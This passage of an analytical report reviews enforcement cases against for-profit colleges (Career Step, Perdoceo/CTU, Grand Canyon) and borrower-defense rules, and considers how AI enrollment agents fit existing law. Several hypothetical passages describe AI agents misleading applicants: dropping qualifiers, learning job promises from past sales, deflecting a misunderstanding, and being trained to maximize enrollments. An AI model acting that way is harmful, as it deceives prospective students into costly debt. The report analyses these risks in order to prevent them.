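Career Step agreed to pay $15.7 million in cash and to cancel about $27.8 million owed by students who had enrolled between February 2020 and February 2023. In March 2025 the FTC sent more than $15.5 million to 42,794 others who had paid for training. The payments averaged about $360 each, while the cheapest program cost $1,899. The settlement did not restore military benefits that people had spent on the courses.

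The company also had to get the cancelled debts removed from credit reports and could no longer withhold diplomas because of them, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had brought in new leadership and improved its procedures.

The order prohibits Career Step from misrepresenting job prospects, employer partnerships, externships and program length, among other things. The FTC's published list of these prohibitions contains no separate rule for AI, but a false placement rate breaks the order whether it comes from a recruiter or a texting service.

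### What approved replies prevent

Aktify's software could not write its own replies, which is strong protection against fabrication. One problem at Career Step was that different recruiters quoted different job-placement rates for the same graduates. An agent with one approved reply about jobs would have avoided this by giving everyone the same rate.

But if that number was 84 percent, everyone who asked would have received a false answer. If Career Step had loaded its email templates and call scripts into the texting service, the software would likewise have repeated their promises about externships and completion times while working exactly as intended. Many obvious tests would have missed this. Comparing each message with the approved list shows whether the agent invented anything, but checking whether the list is true requires enrollment records, survey data and contracts.

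An agent can also mislead people with true replies. Suppose someone texts, "Do most people who start this course end up with a job?" The software sends the closest approved reply, which gives the employment rate for graduates rather than for everyone who starts. Even if that rate is correct, it will mislead someone who doesn't know that three quarters of students drop out.

One remedy is to have the agent pass a question to a person when no reply fits well. Fortune (2016) described a sales assistant made by Conversica that used scripted conversations and handed messages it could not interpret to the sales team. At Career Step, however, the sales team worked on commission and under quotas, so the hardest questions would have gone to people with a financial reason to give an encouraging answer. It would be safer to send those questions to someone whose pay does not depend on enrollments.

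Newer agents lack some of Aktify's protection. A language model that writes its own replies from approved documents can omit a qualification when it shortens a passage. For example, it may change "34 percent of the graduates who answered our survey" to "34 percent of our students," which is false even though the source was accurate.

A model that learns from past sales is even riskier. In *AI Messaging Agent for SMS*, Invoca advertises an agent that is "pre-trained on your best sales conversations" and keeps learning from successful outcomes. If "best" means the conversations that ended in a sale, Career Step's would probably have included many calls in which a recruiter promised someone a job. The agent could then learn to make the same promise without anyone approving it, and there would be no document to correct.

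### A checked claims file

A college or training company could deal with much of this by keeping a list of every factual claim its agent may make, with the evidence for each. Checking that each claim is true is not enough, because, as Holyoak noted, a literally true statement can still be deceptive.

For Career Step's employment figure, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What happened without it |
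|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 505 survey answers, from 2,126 people who finished, out of 9,330 who enrolled | Career Step made claims about "most learners" |
| Meaning | Any job in any field, including one held before the course | The company advertised jobs "in their field" |
| Date | People who enrolled in 2020; expires after one year | Old blog comments with the 84 percent figure stayed online until October 2023 |
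| Source | The survey data, the wording of the question, and the name of whoever checked them | Executives doubted the data, but the claims continued |
| Who may change it | Compliance staff, and nobody who earns money from enrollments | Recruiters sent out rates of up to 94 percent |

With all this written down, the figure is no longer much of a selling point. A careful reviewer would probably reject it, since three quarters of graduates never answered. The agent would then need an approved reply for people who ask about jobs, such as "We don't have reliable figures on how many of our students find work." Without one, the software may give whatever upbeat answer best fits the question.

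Claims without numbers need entries too. For "hiring partner," the source would be the contract's hiring clause, and the CVS contract had none. Lists of employers also need hiring figures. Salesforce describes an agent for Unity Environmental University that can use alumni records and LinkedIn to tell graduates which five companies have hired the most people with their major. A college that gave applicants the same list would need to add how many graduates those companies hired and how many graduates there were in total.

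Some claims, such as Aktify's reply about Army money, depend on rules that the seller does not control. "Per fiscal year" suggests that the $4,000 renews annually, while the FTC wrote that a soldier who has spent it "cannot get more funds." Both may be true if the FTC meant within the same year, but an applicant deciding whether to use up the money needs to know if it renews. The entry should name the Army rule behind the reply and give a date for checking it again.

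Unlike a memo to recruiters, the software can enforce use of the file. The agent can copy each figure from its entry, and a filter can block any message containing a number whose entry is missing or expired. If the agent also records which version of a claim it sent to whom, the company can later send corrections to the people who need them.

Career Step's compliance specialist was right about the claims in 2020 but evidently lacked the power to stop them. Control over the file would have given the specialist that power, at least over the agent's messages. Management could still have taken away that control or overruled the specialist, but the file would then have shown who restored the claim and when.

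The file also has to cover the website, email templates and call scripts. Otherwise, the agent might text an applicant accurate information about job prospects, then connect her to a recruiter who tells her minutes later that the job-placement rate is 94 percent.

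## Career Education Corporation: purchased leads, quotas and the ban on paying per enrollment

Career Step's software texted people who had asked the company for information. Career Education Corporation, an Illinois company that ran several for-profit colleges, also called people who had shown no interest in college. It bought their contact details from lead generators, firms that collect and sell such details. In 2019 Career Education settled with the FTC over how these firms found people, and with 48 states and the District of Columbia over its own recruiting. It renamed itself Perdoceo in January 2020. A former recruiter now alleges in a federal lawsuit that the settlements changed very little.

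His suit also relies on the incentive compensation ban, which played no part in the Ashford and Career Step cases. The ban prohibits colleges that take federal student aid from paying people or firms for success in enrolling students. Congress wrote it with human salespeople in mind, and it applies much more clearly to some AI enrollment agents than to others.

### Job seekers sold as prospective students

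The FTC alleged that since at least 2012, some of the company's lead generators had posed online as official military recruiters or job-finding services. Visitors who wanted a job or a government benefit left their phone numbers. The sites falsely promised not to share them, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC settles with lead generator* (2019). The lead generator then phoned and claimed that the military or an independent adviser recommended one of the company's schools. Next, a telemarketer who could be fired for missing a monthly enrollment quota gave a sales pitch. The company called some people up to six times a day.

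Many of these people already believed something false by the time the telemarketer spoke to them, so the company could profit from deception even if its own staff said nothing untrue. The FTC still held the company responsible. Andrew Smith, who ran the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that a company cannot "skirt the law" by leaving the illegal part to its contractors. A college that buys leads for its enrollment agent to text should expect to be held responsible in the same way.

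The company paid $30 million, which the FTC sent to students as refunds. The refunds averaged more than $3,700, the agency's largest average ever, according to *FTC Sends Nearly $30 Million in Refunds to People Tricked into Enrolling*. That implies about 8,000 recipients. The average refund was roughly ten times Career Step's, but a bachelor's degree from Career Education Corporation typically cost $54,360 to $60,450, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

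The order also required the company to review all the material that lead generators used to market its schools, investigate complaints about them, and stop buying leads obtained by deception. A week after the announcement, Republic Report (2019), a news site that campaigns against abuses by for-profit colleges, searched everyjobforme.com, which offered job listings in exchange for contact details. The job site recommended two schools, both Career Education's. One search so soon after the settlement is weak evidence of how well the company complied later, but it suggests that the company had a lot of marketing material to review.

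### The states' settlement and its monitor

The states had accused the company of using emotionally charged language to pressure people into enrolling and of deceiving them about the total cost. In a January 2019 settlement with the states, the company agreed not to collect $493.7 million in student debts, according to The College Post's *Education Company to Pay $30 Million to Settle Lawsuit With FTC*.

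The debt relief helped people pursued by debt collectors a lot, but it probably cost the company far less than $494 million. According to Perdoceo's 2026 accounts, reproduced by the investor site Boardroom Alpha, the company generally writes off a student's balance once the student has been gone for more than 90 days without paying. If it had the same policy in 2019, it had already written off much of this debt. Inside Higher Ed's *For-Profit Chain Reaches $30 Million Settlement With FTC* reported that the company admitted no wrongdoing in either 2019 settlement.

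The company also promised the states that it would change its recruiting, and a former state attorney general monitored whether it did. The main public account of what recruiters did during that monitoring comes from one of the recruiters, and no court has tested it.

### What a former recruiter alleges

Aidan Peters recruited for Colorado Technical University (CTU), Perdoceo's largest school, from June 2016 to November 2020. CTU teaches almost entirely online. Peters (2026), in *First Amended Complaint Under the False Claims Act*, alleges that managers first expected him to enroll about seven people per session, with eight sessions a year. They wanted every call to end in a "one call conclusion," in which the person completed the paperwork to start school before hanging up, sometimes within 15 or 20 minutes. According to Peters, recruiters told people to scroll quickly through the disclosures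 and the enrollment agreement, and management believed that people were less likely to enroll the longer they thought about it.

Peters also describes a file on each prospective student that recorded goals, fears and reasons for wanting a degree. If a man had said he wanted to be a role model for his son, a recruiter could bring up the son when the man hesitated. Peters alleges that CTU taught recruiters to use shame this way. He also alleges that all recruiters and managers could see the notes, so someone the student had never spoken to could use them. An AI enrollment agent could do the same easily, since it can keep every message a person has sent it.

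#### "Work with" the misunderstanding

Peters's account of the leads resembles the FTC's, but he saw them from the other end of the phone. Some people transferred to him thought they were in the middle of a job interview with a company such as Amazon or Coca-Cola. One man in his 70s, who was in a nursing home and had no computer, had been looking for Social Security grants. Others asked about a free $6,345. (That was the maximum federal Pell Grant for 2020–21, so the offer was probably a distorted description of real aid, most of which would have gone toward tuition.)

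He alleges that management told recruiters to "work with" such misunderstandings by neither confirming nor correcting them and by steering the conversation back to enrolling.

An enrollment agent could easily do the same thing without anyone telling it to. Suppose a woman texts, "Is this for the warehouse job?" and the agent replies, "A degree can open up lots of career options! What would you like to study?" The reply would pass a check for false claims, but she still thinks she is applying for a job, and her question gave the agent good reason to detect that. The Education Department's rule on omissions could cover this, because a reasonable person would want to know that no job was on offer.

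Peters could also tell when a lead generator had come up with a new scheme, because people suddenly started arriving with the same story, such as that military benefits would leave them money for housing. One recruiter hears only some of these stories, but an AI agent could ask everyone "What were you told about us?" and count the answers by lead generator. A college that wanted to catch deceptive firms could then stop buying from any whose leads keep mentioning a grant that does not exist.

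#### Getting in and getting out

Peters alleges that management told recruiters to enroll people first and leave checks for a high school diploma, a computer or the ability to read to later steps. One woman, T.G., could not read or write. He spent hours on the phone spelling out words for her to type into the forms, with two senior managers in offices close enough to hear him. She failed out, then called to say she wanted to kill herself, and he had to ask the police to check on her. CTU later recruited her again, and she failed again.

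To count as a "start," a new student had to post on two online discussion boards, and recruiters would tell reluctant ones to "just post 'hi.'" Peters alleges that people who tried to cancel by email were told they could cancel only by phone, where a manager would try to talk them out of it. Some got six or seven calls a day for two or three weeks. Students who canceled within 15 days owed nothing, but Peters alleges that CTU sent them the letter meant for those who left later and did owe money.

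One student, S.B., started class on April 7, 2020. On April 14, a day after the deadline for dropping out without a penalty, she learned that federal aid would not cover her full tuition. She asked to cancel the same day, but according to Peters, CTU drew out the process for two more weeks and charged her for them. (He does not explain how a deadline of April 13 fits with the 15 free days he describes elsewhere. Perhaps she had joined a session that was already under way.)

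The monitor could listen to recruiters' calls, and managers warned recruiters about this. But Peters alleges that managers used an unrecorded line for calls in which they tried to stop people from canceling. If this is true, the monitor could have listened to every recording and still missed some of the worst pressure. A college using an AI agent could leave the same gap in its records if it kept complete transcripts of the agent's chats but had the agent transfer anyone who typed "cancel" to a person on an unrecorded phone.

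#### How much weight the allegations deserve

Peters has a financial interest in the case. If he wins without the government's help, he gets 25 to 30 percent of the money recovered for the government, and he is also suing over how CTU treated him after he complained. His broadest claim, that nearly every recruiter misled nearly every student, goes beyond what a single recruiter could have observed. At Ashford, where the state did sample calls, 22 percent of the relevant ones were misleading.

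But he gives names, dates and quotations that Perdoceo could check against its own records. He gave the Education Department a sworn declaration in 2021, and he admits misleading students himself. More than a dozen other employees of Perdoceo's two big online schools gave consistent accounts over several years, according to Republic Report's *Ex-Recruiter Sues For-Profit College Chain Perdoceo, Alleging Systematic Fraud* (2026). Perdoceo did not respond to the site's questions about the lawsuit.

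Peters filed the suit under seal in November 2023. The Justice Department investigated and, in November 2025, declined to join. Peters continued alone and filed the amended complaint in January 2026. Perdoceo moved to dismiss it on March 16 and mentioned no ruling in its quarterly report that May. Defendants usually use such a motion to argue that a suit fails even if its factual allegations are true, so the motion does not settle whether the files or the unrecorded line existed.

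### The incentive compensation ban

Peters's other main claim is about pay. CTU had three ranks of recruiter, who earned about $21.63, $22.92 and $24.30, presumably per hour. He alleges that the only real difference between the ranks was how many students each had to enroll. On a conference call in November 2020, a senior director asked how much a start was worth on the recruiters' scorecard. "The whole thing," one recruiter answered, and the director said, "Pretty much."

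Over a full-time year, the gap in pay between the lowest and highest ranks is about $5,500. That is modest for a recruiter who might enroll more than 50 people a year, each of whom could pay the school tens of thousands of dollars, but the ban has no minimum. The statute, as Peters quotes it, forbids any "commission, bonus, or other incentive payment" that depends directly or indirectly on success in securing enrollments or financial aid. Congress added the ban in 1992 after hearing about contests that gave prizes to the salespeople who enrolled the most students, and about the high rate of loan defaults that went with such pay.

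The ban covers "any persons or entities" engaged in recruiting, admissions or decisions about aid, including outside firms as well as employees. The Education Department's regulation, in force since July 2011, defines an incentive payment as money or "something of value" that a person or firm receives for services, unless it is a fixed salary or wage. It defines recruiting to include scheduling an appointment and contact "in any form" with a prospective student.

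A college may still give raises for merit or seniority. CTU claimed to consider other factors in ranking its recruiters, and Peters's supervisor once suggested that he was promoted only for time served. If the case gets that far, much of it will depend on whether CTU actually used those other factors.

#### Two exceptions

The regulation lets a college buy contact details at a set price per name, as long as the price does not depend on what the person does next, such as booking an appointment or enrolling. But a lead generator that earns the same for every name has no reason to care whether the person wants to go to college, and a fake job site is an efficient way to collect names.

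The second exception comes from a guidance letter of March 2011, not from the statute or the regulation. In the letter, the Education Department allowed colleges to give an outside company a share of their tuition if recruiting is only one of a bundle of services the company provides. The others might be technology, support for online courses and career counseling. The company must be independent of the college. The college may not pay the company separately for recruiting, and the company may not pay its own employees for enrollments.

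The department reasoned that a college restrains the outside company's push for enrollments by deciding for itself how many students to admit. This seems optimistic for an online college, which can nearly always admit another student. The company also keeps a large financial interest in every enrollment, and the department relies on the rule about employees to prevent the people who make the calls from sharing that interest.

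#### Enforcement by whistleblower

The Education Department can fine colleges that break the ban, but the fines Peters lists from 2005 to 2014 range from $10,000 to $54,000. The large sums have come from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Each time a college draws down federal aid, it certifies that it is following the rules. If it knows it is breaking the ban, the certification is false, and it can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties. Reckless disregard of the truth counts as knowing, so a college cannot protect itself by never asking how a contractor pays its callers. Anyone with evidence can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The University of Phoenix settled such a case for $67.5 million in 2009.

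By the figures Peters lists, Perdoceo took in about $3.4 billion in federal student aid from 2016 to 2022, and CTU had roughly 60 percent of its students. If a court treated all of CTU's share as money the government should never have paid, triple damages would come to about $6 billion, nearly five times Perdoceo's total assets. No court is likely to award that much, but the risk gives a college good reason to settle before the case reaches a jury.

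Grand Canyon University and its service provider, Grand Canyon Education, settled in December 2025, shortly before trial. They paid $28 million over a former recruiter's claim that their pay plans took enrollments into account, and admitted no liability, according to Morgan Verkamp, one of the law firms that represented her. Her lawyers put her share at 29 percent, which leaves $19.9 million, the same amount that Republic Report (2026), a critic of the industry, said would go back to taxpayers. Republic Report also said that the Justice Department had approved the deal.

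The department had also declined to join that case, so its absence from Peters's suit does not mean the suit will fail. Higher Ed Dive reported that a separate whistleblower case against CTU also went forward without the department after a judge refused to dismiss it. That case was over whether students got the hours of instruction that federal aid requires.

But enforcement through whistleblower suits is less secure than it was. The Justice Department has encouraged its lawyers to dismiss more of them, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which two former executives accused the school of lying about job placements. Some defendants argue that private citizens have no constitutional right to sue on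 the government's behalf. Most trial judges have rejected this argument, but one in Florida accepted it, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). If the Supreme Court agreed with her, enforcement of the ban would depend on government lawyers and on fines that would barely affect a large chain.

### Three contracts for an AI agent

No court or agency seems to have said how the ban applies to AI enrollment agents, so what follows is an interpretation of the ban's wording.

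Suppose a vendor's AI agent texts applicants, and the college pays the vendor $400 for each one who enrolls. The ban plainly covers this, because the vendor is an entity, its software contacts prospective students, and its fee depends on enrollments. This holds even if the vendor says that it only supplies a tool and that the college does the recruiting. Charging per booked appointment would not help the vendor much, since the regulation lists scheduling appointments as a recruiting activity. The exception for contact details would not help much either, because the vendor does far more than provide names.

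If the vendor also ran the college's course software and offered career counseling, it might be able to charge 40 percent of tuition instead of $400 per student. Under the 2011 letter, it could not pay its employees for enrollments, but it could train its software to maximize them, because the software is not an employee and receives no pay.

The ban does not apply if a college pays a vendor a flat fee, such as $10,000 a month, because the payment does not depend on how many people enroll. A fee per conversation is probably allowed too, though it rewards the vendor for contacting people more often. A college that resets the fee each year based on last year's enrollments is paying for enrollments indirectly, which the statute also forbids. It is less clear whether the ban covers a college that keeps the fee the same but drops vendors that enroll too few people. Those vendors have much the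 same incentive, but no payment varies with enrollments.

Suppose the college builds the agent itself and trains it with an outcome reward, which scores the model only on whether the person enrolled. The ban's wording seems to leave a gap here, because the reward is a number that a program uses to adjust the model, not money or "something of value," and the model is neither a person nor an organization that could receive it.

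A whistleblower could argue that this defeats the law's purpose, since Congress wanted to stop colleges from rewarding recruiters for enrolling people whether or not they would benefit. The argument has some force, but I doubt it would win, because a court would have to find an incentive payment when no one was paid.

The ban could still apply to the humans involved. It would clearly cover a vice president of enrollment whose bonus depends on how many people the agent signs up. It might not cover an engineer with the same bonus, because the regulation applies to employees who recruit and the managers responsible for recruiting, and someone whose job is adjusting a model may be neither.

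The ban already had a gap of this kind for human recruiters. A recruiter who must meet a quota or lose her job is under as much pressure as one on commission, but dismissing her is not obviously a "payment" either. Ashford relied on such threats, and according to the FTC, Career Education did too. Software widens the gap because a college no longer needs to pay or threaten anyone to get the same result.

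The rules against misrepresentation would still apply to whatever the agent said. But the ban is easier to enforce, because an investigator can read pay plans without having to prove that any particular call was misleading. The closest equivalent for software would be to check what the college scored the agent on in training and how it chose between versions. The Education Department could ask colleges to certify that neither depended on enrollments, in the agreement where they now promise not to pay commissions. The certification would also have to cover completed applications and booked calls, or colleges would reward those instead.

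## Grand Canyon University: disputed disclosures and a withdrawn federal case

In October 2023 the Education Department tried to fine Grand Canyon University, a Christian university in Phoenix, $37.7 million for misleading doctoral students about costs. The department withdrew the fine in 2025, and that August the FTC dropped a lawsuit over much the same conduct. The university had argued all along that it had told students in its documents about the extra courses they might need, but no court decided whether those disclosures were adequate.

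The university had about 118,000 students, more than 90,000 of them online, when the FTC sued. A publicly traded company, Grand Canyon Education, ran it as a for-profit school from 2004 until July 2018, then transferred the campus and the name to a new nonprofit corporation for more than $870 million. The company still does all the marketing, employs the recruiters and receives 60 percent of the university's revenue. Brian Mueller is president of the university and chief executive of the company.

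### Twenty courses that became thirty-one

The university described its doctoral programs as 20 courses, or 60 credits. According to the FTC, the university's enrollment agreements listed "Total Program Tuition and Fees" of $40,850 to $50,000 for those courses. Students whose dissertations took longer had to keep paying for "continuation courses," which involve no traditional teaching.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona summarized the FTC's figures in *Federal Trade Commission v. Grand Canyon Education, Inc* (2024). People who earned doctorates from 2019 to 2022 took 31 courses on average, and 98.5 percent of graduates needed at least one continuation course. Eleven extra courses cost more than $10,000, roughly a quarter of a typical quoted price.

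The Education Department reached similar conclusions. It found that 78 percent of doctoral graduates paid $10,000 to $12,000 more than the advertised price, Higher Ed Dive reported. In a letter quoted by Current (2023), the department wrote that internal emails showed the university's leaders had known since at least January 2017 that their cost disclosures were "incomplete or misleading." The fine came to about $5,000 for each of the more than 7,500 students who, according to Inside Higher Ed, had been misled.

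These averages leave out everyone who dropped out. The FTC alleged that most doctoral students never got the degree, and that many of them could not afford the extra courses. It also blamed the university for some of the delays. A dissertation had to pass eight levels of review, and students kept paying for courses while they lost time to faculty reassignments and inconsistent demands from reviewers.

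The FTC also objected to advertisements that called the university a nonprofit. Mueller had told an interviewer that the label was "a tremendous advantage," because recruiters could get into high schools that used to turn them away. In November 2019 the Education Department refused to treat the university as a nonprofit because it found that Grand Canyon Education and its shareholders were the main beneficiaries.

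The remaining claims were about telemarketing. The company had made tens of millions of calls since July 2018, including more than a million to people who had asked it to stop or joined the national Do Not Call Registry. Recruiters who missed their targets routinely had to make 80 to 89 calls a day. Some of the people they called had supposedly consented on a web form, but the FTC said the consent wording was in small or pale type, or below the button that people clicked.

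### What the university had put in writing

One agreement, for a doctorate in business administration, listed an estimated total cost of $43,720, based on $702 per credit, and stated in bold that "a minimum of 60 credits" was required. Some agreements added that graduates had needed 5.2 continuation courses on average. Grand Canyon Education argued that students could calculate the cost of extra courses from the price per credit. The university argued that no reasonable doctoral student would have thought people typically finish in 20 courses.

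This argument has some merit. Doctoral applicants have been to college before, and many know that dissertations run late. Biggs, an Arizona congressman, defended the university in *Biggs letter to ED re GCU fine*, pointing out that doctoral programs at many universities have similar statistics. Grand Canyon University's *FTC lawsuit vs. Grand Canyon dismissed against all parties* (2025) adds that the university's accreditor called the disclosures "robust and thorough," that a state agency reviewing colleges for the Department of Veterans Affairs found nothing wrong in 2024, and that the Education Department cited no student complaints when it imposed the fine.

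But the 5.2 figure was out of date, because it covered people who graduated between 2011 and early 2017. If they were the first graduates, as the starting date suggests, their average was bound to be low, because slower students were still working on their dissertations. After the university learned of the FTC's investigation, it posted an average of 9.5 on its website and later raised it to 9.9. A student who read the whole agreement and trusted the older number would have set aside about $5,000 for continuation courses, less than half of what recent graduates paid.

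The university also relied on *Young v. Grand Canyon University*, which a former doctoral student lost in a federal appeals court in 2023. The court found that nothing in the documents promised a degree within 60 credits. But that finding concerned breach of contract, and a seller can mislead a buyer about what a purchase will cost without breaking the contract. The court rejected the student's consumer-fraud claim only because he had not given enough detail.

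### How the federal cases ended

In August 2024 Judge Dominic Lanza of the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Grand Canyon Education Incorporated* that the FTC had no authority to sue the university. The agency can sue a corporation only if it is organized for "its own profit or that of its members," and the university's only member is a nonprofit foundation. The FTC rewrote its complaint, and Lanza dismissed the university from the case again in March 2025.

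The deception claims against Grand Canyon Education and Mueller survived. Lanza called the claim about doctoral costs "a fairly close call." He considered the word "accelerated" puffery, but found that the lists of 20 courses could mislead people if almost every graduate needed more. He wrote that the argument about disclaimers had "some force," but that how a disclaimer changes an advertisement's meaning is "an intensely factual inquiry" he could not settle before hearing evidence. He noted that the defendants had pointed to no disclaimer in the phone script, which described the doctorate as "20 courses, which is 60 credits."

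He never heard that evidence. By May 2025 the Education Department had withdrawn its fine. According to the university, the department found no wrongdoing and said it would not "persecute and prosecute colleges and universities based on their religious affiliation." On August 15 all three FTC commissioners voted to drop the lawsuit. The FTC's *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) requires no payment and bars the agency from bringing the same claims again.

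The commissioners explained their decision in the one-page *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025). They cited the losses on two motions to dismiss, the withdrawal of the fine, and a decision by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) confirming the university's nonprofit status. They also cited a November 2024 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the Education Department had used the wrong legal standard when it refused to recognize the university as a nonprofit. They called the case "a lost cause" that now offered consumers "very little upside relative to the cost."

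Republic Report's *MAGA FTC Offers Pathetic Excuses for Dropping Case Over Grand Canyon U* (2025) argued the same day that none of this undermined the evidence that students had been deceived about costs, and that the commissioners had not commented on that evidence. The university said the decision "fully exonerates" it.

On doctoral costs, the critics have the better argument. The FTC's two losses concerned whom it could sue. The remaining defendants included the company that employed the recruiters and took 60 percent of the revenue, so a victory could still have brought students money. The commissioners had more reason to doubt the FTC's claim about nonprofit status after the Ninth Circuit and IRS decisions. But Lanza had ruled that this claim depended on what students understood by "nonprofit," which no agency's classification could settle. The withdrawal did not exonerate the university,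 because nobody had ruled on whether its students were misled.

### When a document can correct a conversation

Ashford's owner, Zovio (2022), had also argued that students received "clear and unavoidable written disclosures" before they enrolled. It lost because, under California law, separate disclosures cannot cure a deceptive statement. The San Diego County Superior Court took this rule from older cases, including one in which a bank quoted customers a low interest rate and gave the real one later in the loan papers. Ashford contested only the penalty on appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Appellate court upholds $21 million judgment against for-profit college* (2024), so no higher court reviewed how the judge applied the rule to recruiting calls.

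The best argument for the rule is that what people have already heard affects how they read documents. Alison Tomko, the student who wanted to teach in Pennsylvania, noticed Ashford's accurate written disclaimer about teaching licenses and asked her recruiter about it. The recruiter told her "there would be no issue," and she believed that over the disclaimer.

Under the federal test, which looks at the overall impression, a disclosure can cure a misleading claim. The FTC argued in the Grand Canyon case that a disclosure does so only if it is "sufficiently prominent and unambiguous." The test leaves more room for the university's defense and for dispute.

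The California and federal rules differ less for Grand Canyon's agreements than for its phone calls. California courts also read each advertisement as a whole, so even the San Diego judge would have considered the bold sentence about a minimum alongside the price. That sentence probably would not have been enough, because "minimum" suggests that some people finish in 60 credits, and hardly anyone did. Under California's rule, an accurate agreement sent later would not excuse the phone script. Under the federal test, a court would have to work out what students believed after both the call and the agreement.

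A drawback of California's rule is that it gives a seller little credit for an honest correction. If a recruiter quotes the wrong price on Monday and emails a clear correction on Tuesday, Monday's call can still count as a violation, though the judge can keep the penalty small. In its review of Ashford's calls, the state excused statements that recruiters clearly took back before hanging up. But an AI agent's text conversation with one applicant may go on for weeks, so it is harder to say how late a correction can come and still count.

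### An AI agent that links to the correct page

Suppose a college with Grand Canyon's prices uses an enrollment agent, and an applicant asks it what a doctorate will cost in total. The college has a web page that accurately describes the continuation courses. The agent could answer in several ways:

| Reply in the chat | California's rule | Federal test |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 20 courses, and the total is $43,720. Full details here." | Deceptive, if the court treats the linked page as a separate disclosure | Probably deceptive, since "full details" gives no hint that the total is wrong |
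| "It's $43,720 for the minimum of 60 credits. Some students need more. See this page." | Probably deceptive, since nearly all graduates needed more | Open to argument, and close to Grand Canyon's actual defense |
| "Plan on about $54,000. The listed price is $43,720, but graduates took 11 extra courses on average." | Not deceptive about the cost | Not deceptive about the cost |

The college could best defend the first reply by arguing that the correct page was one tap away, and so much easier to find than page 200 of a catalog. But an applicant who has just received a precise answer has no reason to tap. The college may have records of how many people opened the link. If only 1 in 20 did, the college would find it hard to argue that the page corrected the impression left by the chat.

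It should also keep a copy of the page as it looked on the day of the chat. After the FTC sued, the university added details to its website that were missing from the FTC's earlier screenshot. Lanza followed the link, saw them, and criticized the FTC in a draft ruling for leaving out important details. He apologized to the agency in his final order.

The third reply is the only safe one, and sending it costs the college nothing extra. A recruiter may forget to mention continuation courses on a long call, but a college can require its software to mention them whenever it quotes the price. The college should also test how the agent responds when an applicant reads the page and returns with concerns. If the agent answers, "Don't worry, that's mostly people who fall behind," it has done what Tomko's recruiter did.

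### Enforcement that depends on who is in office

The university attributes the federal cases to a campaign by Biden administration officials against a Christian school, while its critics blame the Trump administration for abandoning them. If either side is right, the outcome depended more on who was in office than on what recruiters told students. Public Citizen's *Dept. of Education fines university $37M for misleading students on costs* described the fine as the first significant action by an enforcement unit that the Biden administration had re-established two years earlier. The Trump administration withdrew the fine before the evidence was tested at trial.

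These cases can outlast a presidential term. California's suit against Ashford took more than four years to reach a judgment and more than six to finish the appeal. The FTC sued Grand Canyon Education in December 2023, so a new administration was always likely to inherit the case. New officials can also end a case more easily than they can revive one. Because the FTC dismissed its claims with prejudice, a future commission that disagreed with the dismissal could sue only over new conduct.

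Lanza's rulings also suggest a limit on what the FTC can do about AI agents. The FTC may have no authority over a nonprofit college that builds and operates its own agent. It could still sue a for-profit vendor that ran the agent, much as it could sue Grand Canyon Education. The Education Department's rules and state consumer laws would apply in both cases.

Private lawsuits depend less on the agencies' priorities. The whistleblower settlement over recruiters' pay in December 2025 came after both agencies had given up their own cases. Two former doctoral students, Tanner Smith and Qimin Wang, sued Grand Canyon Education in June 2024 over continuation courses that had added more than $8,000 to their costs. A judge has refused to dismiss their suit, according to Religion Unplugged's *Lawsuit Against Grand Canyon University Over Costs Clears First Hurdle*, and it continued after the FTC dropped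 its own. Students may have trouble proving what a recruiter told them on the phone years earlier, but someone who got the wrong price from an AI agent by text may still have the message.

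## Borrower defense: how a recruiter's false statement can cancel a student's loan

Under borrower defense, a student misled by a recruiter can ask the Education Department to cancel her federal loans without suing anyone, and the department can then try to recover the money from the college. Congress created this right in 1993 and left the details to the department, which issued rules in 1994, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Borrowers rarely used the 1994 rules until 2015, when Corinthian Colleges went bankrupt and its former students applied in large numbers, according to *Borrower Defense to Repayment*, a report by the Republican majority of the House Committee on Education and the Workforce.

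### From application to bill

According to Federal Student Aid's *School Notification Process Under the 1994 and 2016 Borrower Defense to Repayment* (2026), an announcement by the department's student loan office, a claim under either of those rules goes through these steps:

1. The borrower fills in an application describing what the school said or did, and attaches any evidence.
2. The department sends the application to the school before judging its merits. The school has 60 days to respond if it wants to.
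3. The department gathers other evidence and decides. For a misrepresentation, it typically wants facts that answer "who, what, when, where, why, and how."
4. If the claim succeeds, the department cancels (or "discharges") the loans and may refund past payments.
5. Later, the department decides whether to seek the cost from the school. The school then receives the application again, along with the reasons for the decision, and can contest the bill before a hearing officer.

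The school becomes a party only at the last step, so a borrower can win her claim and the school can still win its own case later. If both win, taxpayers cover the loan.

The third step is the difficult one for borrowers, since few have a recording of a phone call from years ago and they often depend on evidence that someone else collected. Under the 2016 rule, a contested court judgment against the school can support a claim. McCarthy, who works on policy for the national association of financial aid administrators, noted that a judgment won by a state attorney general counts. Chopra (2019), then an FTC commissioner, argued in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the agency should publish evidence from its investigations so that borrowers could use it.

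The 2016 rule also let the department group many borrowers whose claims rested on common facts and cancel all their loans together. The group could include people who had never applied.

### What the borrower has to prove

The date of the loan mostly determines which rule applies. The comparison below relies on the House committee's account of the rules and the U.S. Department of Education's summary of the 2022 version.

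| Rule | Covers | What the borrower must show | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Loans made before July 2017 | Something the school did that would give the student grounds to sue under state law | In use |
| 2016 | Loans made from July 2017 through June 2020 | A substantial misrepresentation that the borrower reasonably relied on to his or her detriment, a breach of contract, or a court judgment against the school | In use |
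| 2019 | Loans made since July 2020 | A misrepresentation of a material fact, made knowingly or recklessly, that the borrower reasonably relied on and lost money by | In force, but the department had not begun notifying schools of claims |
| 2022 | Applications received since July 2023 or pending then, whatever the loan date | Misconduct by the school, on a list that now included aggressive recruitment, and harm serious enough to justify relief | Blocked by a court and delayed by Congress |

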